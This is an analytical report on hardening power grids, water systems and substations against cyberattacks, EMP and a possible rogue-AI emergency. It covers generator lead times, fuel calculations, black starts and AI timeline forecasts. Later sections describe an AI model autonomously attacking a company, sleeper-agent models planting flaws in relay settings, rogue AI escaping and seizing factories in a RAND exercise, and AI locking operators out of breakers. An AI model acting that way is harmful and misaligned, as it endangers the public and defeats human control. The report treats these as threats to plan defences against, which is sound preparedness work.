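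Isolation also creates risks, because isolated systems miss software updates and staff have to carry data in on removable drives that may be infected. Disconnecting a system doesn't remove malicious code already inside it, so operators also need a recovery plan.

Taking controllers off the public internet is the best first step because it is quick and cheap. According to the consultancy Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026), CISA says new attack tools built on AI agents change the speed and scale of attacks but not the tactics. A utility that can't update its controllers within days can still remove the connection attackers would use.

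### Working by hand

In July 2026, attackers broke into the controls of hundreds of American water systems in at least 12 states.

*Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that many of the affected devices should not have been online, and that some had default passwords or no password.

Two Minnesota cities coped well with cyberattacks. In Braham, workers isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the water plant in about 90 minutes, a city official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Residents kept their water because the city's tower usually holds about two days' supply, according to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026). In Plymouth, attackers compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations. The city disconnected the controllers from the cellular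 network and ran the equipment manually until it had dealt with the breach.

In Clayton County, Georgia, water pressure dropped and the utility told its nearly 300,000 customers to boil their water, according to Straight Arrow's *12 states, 100 towns*. Manual control can restore pressure, but it can't remove contamination that may have entered the pipes while pressure was low.

These utilities also still had electricity, phones and outside help. Running by hand for months would be much harder. Suppose a city has to check 16 sites every four hours, and each visit takes half an hour including the drive. One round takes 8 hours of work, so six rounds a day fill six full shifts, seven days a week. A city might manage that for a week by canceling other work, but to continue for months it would need to train extra people beforehand.

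Protective relays at a substation can still trip breakers without a link to the control room, as long as the station's batteries last. But the utility can't monitor or switch equipment remotely without that link, so workers have to read the meters on site, report by radio and operate the switches themselves.

Each relay also depends on settings that determine how much current trips it and how quickly. If an attacker erases them, or a crew installs a blank replacement, the relay can't work properly until someone loads the correct settings. A utility should therefore keep offline copies of the settings and the relay's built-in software, and practice restoring them. Castellanos points out that recovery software may need to contact a licensing server to run, so a backup that works in an ordinary test could fail when the internet is down.

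CISA has begun assessing how well some operators can run in isolation, but layoffs and retirements have reduced staff at the regional offices that support this work. Alger (2026) reports in *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* that the agency is also reducing its services for critical infrastructure. Utilities would therefore be unwise to count on much federal help.

### Backup power, and how it becomes slow

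When the grid fails, a battery can take over almost instantly but usually lasts only hours. A generator needs a few seconds to start and then runs as long as it has fuel and doesn't break down. An automatic transfer switch changes the building's power supply from the grid to the generator.

Small generators are fairly quick to get, while large ones are not. These are the lead times in Global Power Supply's *Generator Lead Times in 2026* (2026):

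| Equipment | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Standby diesel generator, 25–400 kW | 12–26 weeks |
| Standby diesel generator, 500–600 kW | 12–30 weeks |
| Standby diesel generator, 750–1,000 kW | 12–39 weeks |
| Standby diesel generator, 1,250–3,250 kW | 52–70 weeks |
| Mobile diesel generator, 35–1,000 kW | 12–39 weeks |
| Natural gas generator, 70–500 kW | 26–39 weeks |
| Automatic transfer switch, 250–4,000 amps | 7–31 weeks |

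Global Power Supply has an interest in stressing factory delays because it sells generators from its own stock, but other estimates for large units are even longer. Hunterbrook, a publisher that discloses investment positions, reports waits of up to 107 weeks at the major manufacturers. Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up* gives lead times of one to three years for engine generators and two to four years for large turbines.

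Data centers are a large part of the reason for the long wait for generators. *Caterpillar expands production of engines and turbines to meet data center demand* (Owens, 2026) reports that the company's order backlog, which also includes other machinery, reached $78 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost double the year before. Trailer-mounted gas turbines used to be a fast alternative, but data center developers have bought so many that waits now stretch to 2030 (Tom's Hardware, *Jet engine shortages threaten AI data center expansion*).

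Permits can slow a project further. Backup generators face intense permitting requirements in Virginia and California, according to Data Center Frontier's *Generac Sharpens Focus on Data Center Power*. Suppose a hospital needs 2,500 kW of backup power, and engineering and installation take three months each. The hospital applies for the permit and orders the generator at the same time, once engineering is done. If the permit takes 12 months and the generator takes 70 weeks, or about 16 months, the project takes 22 months. Three 1,000-kW generators could arrive in 9 months, but the project would still take 18 months because of the permit.

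Renting generators is faster. Caterpillar's *Winning the Race to Revenue* says that temporary power can be ready in weeks and stay for years. But rental companies don't keep enough generators to supply every hospital and water plant in a region at once. A priority contract moves one customer ahead of others but doesn't increase the number of generators. Installing a connection point beforehand helps more, because crews can then plug in whatever generator arrives without rewiring the building.

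A microgrid is a local network with its own power sources that can disconnect from the main grid and keep running. A town could build one around its water plant, clinic and phone exchange so that they share generators. Solar panels and batteries would make the fuel last longer. Linking existing generators might take months, but a microgrid that depends on a new large generator will take at least as long as getting the generator.

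### How long the fuel lasts

The running time of a generator is

$$T = \frac{V}{P \times s}$$

where *V* is the fuel in the tank, *P* is the load and *s* is the fuel used per kilowatt-hour. Midwest Generators, a dealer, lists a 2,500-kW diesel generator with a 3,750-gallon tank. Suppose it carries a load of 1,500 kW and uses 0.07 gallons per kilowatt-hour. It then burns 105 gallons an hour, and a full tank lasts about 36 hours. At full load it would last about 21.

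Running a hospital's generators at 1,500 kW for two weeks would take about 35,000 gallons of fuel, or a 7,500-gallon tanker roughly every three days. One hospital could manage that, but 100 similar sites would need about 34 tankers a day. Halving the load would make a full tank last almost three days, so deciding in advance which equipment to switch off is as useful as a second tank and much cheaper.

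The Australian Cyber Security Centre expects operators to compete for fuel and vendors in a crisis, so fuel on site is more reliable than a delivery contract. Stored fuel also needs checking, and in June, NSA (2026) and other agencies urged operators to secure the electronic gauges that monitor storage tanks. Staff should also know how to measure the fuel by hand.

### Restarting a dead grid

Most large power plants need electricity to start their pumps, fans and controls. If the whole grid goes down, operators must first start a few plants that can start on their own, such as hydroelectric plants or gas turbines with their own diesel generators. This process is called a black start. The first plant sends power along a chosen line to a larger plant, which then starts. Operators reconnect customers in small blocks, because a sudden jump in demand could shut the plants down again. Demand is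 also higher than usual at first, since heaters and refrigerators all switch on together. Once several areas are running steadily, operators match their voltage and timing and connect them.

Drills can expose problems in the restart process that are cheap to fix. A power line that the restart plan relies on may be out of service for maintenance, or a crew may not know where to go when the phones are down. Substation batteries are another weak point. If a station's batteries last 8 hours and power doesn't reach it for 20 hours, its relays and breakers will stop responding before the operators need them. A small portable generator can keep the batteries charged.

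Within months, planners can improve a grid's ability to black start by adding radios, spare batteries and stored control parts. These can't help if the chosen route runs through a destroyed transformer, so planners also need a second route and a second starting plant where the grid allows it.

### Stopgaps against an electromagnetic pulse

Full protection against HEMP requires tests and changes at each substation, but some partial measures are much quicker. *Urgent and Immediate Options for EMP Protection*, from EIS Council, a group that promotes infrastructure resilience, recommends storing unpowered spare relays, radios and backup computers on site in conductive bags or enclosures. It also suggests adding surge protectors to power cables and replacing some signal cables with fiber. Utilities should keep contact details for heavy-haul companies on paper, so they can arrange to move a transformer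 while the internet is down.

EIS Council acknowledges that these steps are less effective than built-in protection. Bags protect the spare relays, but relays in service can still fail, and spares do not stop the slow E3 currents that threaten transformers.

Repairs would also take time. A utility with relays at 1,000 line terminals and ten crews that can each repair one terminal a day would need five days if the pulse damaged 5 percent of the terminals, as in EPRI's milder case, and 15 days if it damaged 15 percent. The crews would first have to find out which relays had failed, and the utility would need the right spare for each model.

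Spare relays are still a good purchase because they are also useful after a cyberattack or an ordinary failure. After a cyberattack, however, the utility has to block the route the attacker used before it connects the spares.

### Preparing now for slower work

A utility can also do the slow parts of a larger project before it decides to build. More generator buyers now look for a supplier before they finish the specification, according to *Understanding Generator Lead Times and Project Planning* (2026), by the equipment dealer Cleveland Brothers.

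The 41-month transformer project shows how much time early work can save. The table uses the earlier estimate of 7 to 14 months for an order that skips the queue, and assumes that any reserved slot is available when the utility makes its decision.

| What the utility has ready | Time left after the decision |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41 months |
| Engineering | 35 months |
| Engineering and permits | 35 months |
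| Engineering and a factory slot | 18–20 months |
| Engineering, permits and a factory slot | 13–20 months |
| Engineering, permits and a suitable transformer | 6 months |

An early permit can save up to five months, but only if the utility also has a factory slot. A factory slot matters less for a simple wall. With the design, permits and materials ready, the 10-month wall described earlier would take only three months to build.

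Engineering and permits cost much less than the equipment, so they are a sensible first step even for projects that may never go ahead. But permits can expire, and designs go out of date as sites change. Reserving a factory slot costs more than this early work, so utilities should reserve slots for standard designs they could use at several sites.

Stocking spare parts can also shorten repairs. A replacement bushing can take up to two years to arrive, and one broken bushing can keep an otherwise sound transformer out of service if the utility has no matching spare. Utilities could start by stocking bushings that fit their most important transformers.

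### Can stopgaps become an excuse?

Full fuel tanks and written emergency plans may make it easier for a manager to postpone building a wall or installing a new transformer. The agencies behind CI Fortify recognize this danger. The Australian Cyber Security Centre accepts software barriers between networks as an interim measure but warns operators not to rely on them long term. CISA (2026) calls physical isolation the most risk-effective solution.

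There is little evidence that stopgaps delay lasting protection, and many utilities have neither. US agencies warned in April 2026 that hackers were exploiting industrial controllers, and repeated the warning on July 22, but the July attacks still reached controllers connected to the internet. Small towns often lack the money and staff for even cheap fixes.

Quick measures compete with the slow ones for engineers and managers' attention, which is a reason to keep the list short, but most don't compete for factory slots or heavy construction crews. In the illustrative country with 500 sites, the first hardened substation won't be ready for 41 months, so stopgaps will be the only new protection if the emergency comes before then.

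Regulators could reduce the risk of delay by approving each temporary measure together with a funded, dated plan to replace it. They should also leave temporary measures out of the coverage figures, so that a substation isn't counted as hardened because it has a spare relay in a bag. Manual drills and offline backups need no end date, because even a fully hardened grid would need them.

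## Could hardening be finished before an AI emergency, and would it help?

Hardening a few hundred substations takes most of a decade, while forecasts for highly capable AI range from 2027 to the second half of the century. A program that starts now will not finish a single site in time if the earliest forecasts are right, but it will finish years early if a large panel of experts is right. Even a finished program would probably not stop an AI system with an overwhelming advantage, though it would still help against weaker systems, people using AI, storms and war.

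### When could the danger arrive?

Most forecasters predict what AI will be able to do rather than the crises it might cause, so planners have to work from those forecasts. Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicted that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. It gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

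The forecasters' dates moved mainly because of an estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI models. METR thought Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasters worked out that AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, in their most aggressive model, a speed-up that large had less than a 4 percent chance. A forecast that moves this much on one estimate could move back, and the forecasters warn that their modeling may contain errors.

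The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, gives much later dates. It asked when most of the panel would agree that a commercial AI system could outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave a median of 2047.

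The panel's milestone is stricter than a grid planner needs, because an AI system could be dangerous to substations long before it outperforms good lawyers and accountants at a reasonable price.

Recent experience is another reason not to rely on the late dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, but experts also underestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one in September 2026. However, most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output so far, so new abilities may take time to change the physical world.

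Some estimates fall in between. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, cite a simple METR model in which AI performs over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032.

### How long would the emergency last?

The date of an emergency determines how much utilities can build beforehand. Once it begins, the damage can last much longer than the attack that causes it. An hour-long attack could leave a city short of power for two years if it destroys transformers that have no spares.

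The length of takeoff also determines whether a utility could wait for clear signs of danger before starting work. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that, at the pace they measured then, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. A utility that ordered a transformer at the start of that takeoff and waited the average 29 months would receive it most of a year after the takeoff ended.

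Forecasters disagree about this length too. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an August forecast from the same group, Brendan Halstead set a minimum takeoff of six months in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for delays the model might miss. He also thought takeoffs of five years or more would be quite unlikely if AI sped up the development and production of computer hardware.

AI companies could give hardening programs some more time by slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He later proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model for their own AI research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated from a model that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four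 months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted would delay it by 37 days. A hardening program that finishes 60 sites a year could complete about 20 more in four months, but only if it had already finished its first site.

### What a program could finish

Suppose a country has 300 sites to harden. The first takes 2.5 years, and crews then finish 60 a year. The earlier coverage formula shows that half the sites have protection after five years and all of them after 7.5. The table compares this plan with two improvements, counting time from the planned start date.

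| When the emergency comes | Original plan | Start a year earlier | Finish 120 sites a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 6 months | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| After 2 years | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| After 3 years | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| After 5 years | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| After 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Starting a year earlier is better than doubling the rate if the emergency comes 1.5 to 3.5 years after the planned start, and worse if it comes 3.5 to 6.5 years after. Neither change helps before 1.5 years, and both give full coverage after 6.5 years.

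A planner who doesn't know when the emergency will come can average a plan's coverage over the possible dates, weighted by their probability. Suppose the emergency has a 25 percent chance of coming after two years, a 25 percent chance after five, and a 50 percent chance after ten. The original plan would then protect 62.5 percent of sites on average. Starting a year earlier raises that to 70 percent, doubling the rate raises it to 75 percent, and doing both raises it to 80 percent. The original plan protects no sites if the emergency comes after two years, but it is still worth having because it has a 75 percent chance of protecting at least half of them.

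If the program started in December 2026, the first site would be ready in mid-2029 and the last in mid-2034. Coverage would be zero throughout 2027, when Lifland and colleagues expect AI to replace human AI researchers. It would rise from about 50 to 70 percent during 2032, the date in METR's simple model, and reach 100 percent about five years before the panel's 25 percent date of 2039. A country under attack might move faster, as Ukraine did with its transformer shelters, but building shelters doesn't require waiting for a factory to make transformers.

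Attackers' abilities may grow much faster than the program progresses. Fist and colleagues estimate that AI's hacking abilities double roughly every five months. If that continued, those abilities would double six times before the first site was ready. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper by Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), describes defense planning in terms of two clocks, one for building defenses and one for the technology available to attackers. Planners have relied on the two staying in step, and the researchers expect AI to end that.

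### What officials wished they had

RAND has tested how officials might respond if the crisis came first. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. In each two-hour run, the players acted as the president's senior national security advisers and had to recommend a response. Across the four runs, current and former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and other organizations filled the rest.

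In the first turn, a cyberattack strikes self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the controls of water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, have spread around the world, and are taking over factories.

The players' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they wanted to respond assertively to what they considered an act of war. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to stop it spreading. They could not easily do both, so they valued measures that made sense whoever the attacker was, such as strengthening the cyberdefenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised. Physical hardening has the same advantage, because walls and spare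 parts are useful regardless of who attacked.

In all four runs, players wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure, in case the main ones were too badly compromised to recover easily. They also wanted to shut down particular machines without shutting down everything, and to know which vulnerable infrastructure to disconnect first. Their discussions also suggested a need for manual backups. In one run, players wanted secure communications because the AI would probably have compromised ordinary networks. Ideas for fighting back ranged from isolating a single data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

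The exercise is weak evidence about which defenses would work, since its designers decided in advance how far the AI had spread. It is more useful for showing which capabilities officials would find they lacked. A government could not build most of these in the week between the two turns. The players mostly asked for digital capabilities. The report gives finance, food and health care as examples of where backups are needed, but its list of desired capabilities doesn't mention spare transformers, even though a backup computer for a hospital or bank still needs power.

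### How much resilience plans cover the grid

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a RAND paper, proposes a strategy based partly on how the United States and the Soviet Union stabilized their nuclear rivalry. Frelinger and Mueller worry that countries will race toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work, because they expect the winner to gain a lasting advantage. The strategy aims for the United States to avoid disaster however the race turns out, rather than to win it or slow it down. The country would do this by making its AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons.

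That ecosystem presumably includes data centers and their power supply, so the strategy could justify hardening some substations. But a plan centered on the AI industry might not protect a town's water pumps. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by another RAND researcher, Mazarr, also favors resilience, along with mutual restraint, as an alternative to threatening preventive war.

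The Institute for Progress has more detailed proposals. Fist and colleagues make 23 recommendations, but their chapter on resilience covers only cybersecurity and biological threats. The cybersecurity measures include giving infrastructure operators AI tools and free computing power to find and fix software flaws. These measures could protect a substation's controls, but they don't provide walls or spare equipment.

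The biological measures, which include stockpiles of respirators and factories kept ready to make medical supplies, are closer to physical hardening. Fist and colleagues argue that biological attackers mainly lack knowledge, while defenders are limited mainly by manufacturing and physical infrastructure. AI makes knowledge easier to get, so it helps attackers more. The same reasoning seems to apply to the grid, where AI can help an attacker find a critical transformer much faster than a factory can replace it.

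Yet the institute discusses transformers in a separate chapter, on getting enough electricity for AI, where it recommends using the Defense Production Act and federal financing to expand domestic production of transformers, switchgear, cable and turbines. It also supports faster permitting and a fund through which data center developers would help pay for grid equipment and transmission. It cites an estimate that such a fund could raise $15 billion to $25 billion over five years.

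More factories would eventually speed up hardening, but data centers could buy up the extra transformers. If the fund bought transformers of standard designs and kept some as shared spares, the same money would also prepare the grid for an emergency. The idea of keeping medical factories ready could work for transformers too. A government could pay a manufacturer to keep a winding line and a test bay available for urgent orders, although it would have to find trained workers for them.

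### Would it matter against a far stronger system?

An AI system far more capable than its opponents could get around a wall by reprogramming the relays behind it, tricking staff into opening breakers, or attacking unprotected sites. It could also sabotage the trucks and factories needed for repairs. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, warn that efforts to contain an AI may fail if it gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. Generous and colleagues add that threats of retaliation may not deter it.

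Such an AI system might take over the grid instead of destroying it, because its computers need electricity. Walls and spare equipment would not help in that case.

Physical hardening probably wouldn't change the outcome against an opponent like this. The case for it depends on other kinds of emergency, which may well come first because AI systems can do harm long before they have an overwhelming advantage. Fist and colleagues describe how, in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model attacked the AI company Hugging Face on its own. The model was still running on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could deactivate it after discovering the attack. Anthropic then checked its own models and found three similar incidents. If a system at about this level got into a utility's controls, it might damage a few transformers, which a modest stock of spares could replace.

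Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects AI accidents to keep happening, as they do with other complex technologies. He argues that countries prepared for these accidents could do better than less prepared countries that developed the technology first. His argument is about resilience in general, but it applies well to spares and backup power because they are useful every time something breaks.

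Attackers who plan with AI still face physical limits. A concrete wall is just as hard to shoot through when AI chose the target. AI could help attackers find the substations whose loss would cause the widest outages, so those are the ones to protect first.

A slower takeoff would give utilities more time to build. If it lasted five years and the 300-site program began on the first day, half the sites would be protected by the end. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk from AI very small would take many years of slowdown, probably with international agreement. If governments agreed to a ten-year slowdown, the whole program could be finished within it, but a country that waited for the agreement to start building would lose some of the available time.

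Hardening also makes recovery faster, and it could make a deliberate shutdown less dangerous. The players in RAND's exercise wanted to disconnect vulnerable infrastructure before the AI reached it. A government could do that with much less harm if hospitals had working generators, staff could run water plants by hand, and operators had practiced restarting the grid.

Much of the work is worth doing even if no AI emergency comes. Spare transformers are just as useful after a fire or a storm, neutral blocking devices also protect against solar storms, and walls and shelters would help in an ordinary war.

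If takeoff lasts only days, several of these arguments fail:

- **More time to build.** This fails completely, since no crew can finish a substation in days.
- **Weaker systems and human attackers.** They would still be a threat in the years before takeoff, but AI would pass through the intermediate stages too quickly for defenses built against them to matter much during it.
- **Faster recovery.** This helps only if people regain control, which a system with an overwhelming advantage might prevent.
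- **Storms and war.** The benefits continue up to takeoff, and afterward if people still run the grid.

Someone certain that a takeoff lasting days will begin next year should therefore spend money on preventing or controlling it, not on power transformers. Few people have grounds for that much certainty. Even the AI Futures Project gave very fast takeoffs a lower probability in its August model, because companies need time to retrain their systems after each improvement.

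### Could AI speed up the building?

AI that could automate all white-collar work could do much of the design and paperwork for hardening. The time saved would depend on which step takes longest. If AI cut engineering in the 41-month transformer project from 6 months to 1, and permits from 12 months to 3, the project would finish only five months sooner, because of the wait for the transformer. If AI also saved five months on the first site in the 300-site program, coverage after five years would rise from 50 to about 58 percent. Doubling the number of sites finished each year would raise it to 100 percent.

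AI could help more with new transmission lines. Fist and colleagues cite a Department of Energy finding that these projects take about ten years on average to plan, permit and build, and they call the delays policy choices rather than physical limits. AI could compare thousands of routes and look for conflicts with military ranges, wildlife or historic sites before the developer applies. It could also draft much of an environmental study. But officials still have to make a decision they can defend in court, landowners still have to negotiate, and opponents can use AI to write longer objections.

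The evidence from 2026 is mostly about software and research. Fist and colleagues report that in one experiment on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. This makes it plausible that AI will soon do demanding engineering work too. Published measurements of the time AI saves on a substation design or a power line permit are hard to find, so the savings in the examples above are assumptions.

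AI could help transformer factories more if their main constraint were a shortage of engineers. Factories build most large designs only once, so AI that finished a custom design in a day could save weeks on almost every order. But it would not shorten the queue much at a plant that lacked coil winders or test-bay space.

Robots might eventually take over some of that work, as well as construction. They would first need to learn the manual work of winding large coils, and to work safely near high-voltage equipment at sites that all differ. Somebody would also have to manufacture the robots. Some steps would remain slow even with plenty of robots, because insulation has to dry, concrete has to harden, a 170-ton load has to cross bridges carefully, and grid operators can take only a few transformers out of service at a time.

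Another problem with waiting for AI to do the work is that the same progress that made transformer factories faster could leave less time to use them. Eli Lifland shortened his takeoff forecast in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* partly because he expects AI to speed up hardware production and the wider economy.

Utilities also need AI they can trust. Fist and colleagues warn of "sleeper agents," models that behave normally until something triggers them. If a utility let such a model write the relay settings for 300 substations, the model could put the same weakness in all of them. Engineers would have to check the work independently, which would use up some of the time saved. The safest use of AI today is probably to prepare designs and permit applications that people can review before an emergency.

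### Would a tougher grid protect a rogue AI?

A grid that is harder to knock out could also keep a rogue AI's computers running, but hardening doesn't stop the grid's owners from turning off the power. Operators can still open a breaker that has a protective wall around it, and a spare transformer carries no power until a crew connects it. Operators could lose the ability to cut power if an AI took control of the breakers or locked them out.

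A manual disconnect switch at each large data center would reduce that danger. Staff should be able to operate it without software, and also to stop the backup generators. In RAND's exercise, some players thought shutdown switches would need to be physically built into equipment in case its software was compromised. Players in two runs also raised concerns about security and civil rights. A switch that works over the internet would give hackers a new way to cause an outage, so a local one is safer.

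Keeping the whole grid fragile would be a poor substitute. Data centers generally have backup generators, so they could keep running while homes and many water pumps lost power. In the earlier fuel example, a full tank lasted about 36 hours, but an AI with human helpers might arrange deliveries. A blackout in one country would also do little to stop a system that had copied itself to computers in others.

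Hardening the AI industry itself involves a more difficult trade-off. The Rideout strategy would make American AI harder for a rival to disrupt, which might make a strike less tempting. But the same protection could make it harder for the US government to stop an AI system that had escaped control. In November 2025, RAND published a paper on last-resort responses to a rogue AI, including a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse.

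Public money for hardening should therefore go first to hospitals, water systems and the substations that supply them. Before a data center gets a hardened power supply, regulators should require its operator to show that staff can shut the center down by hand.
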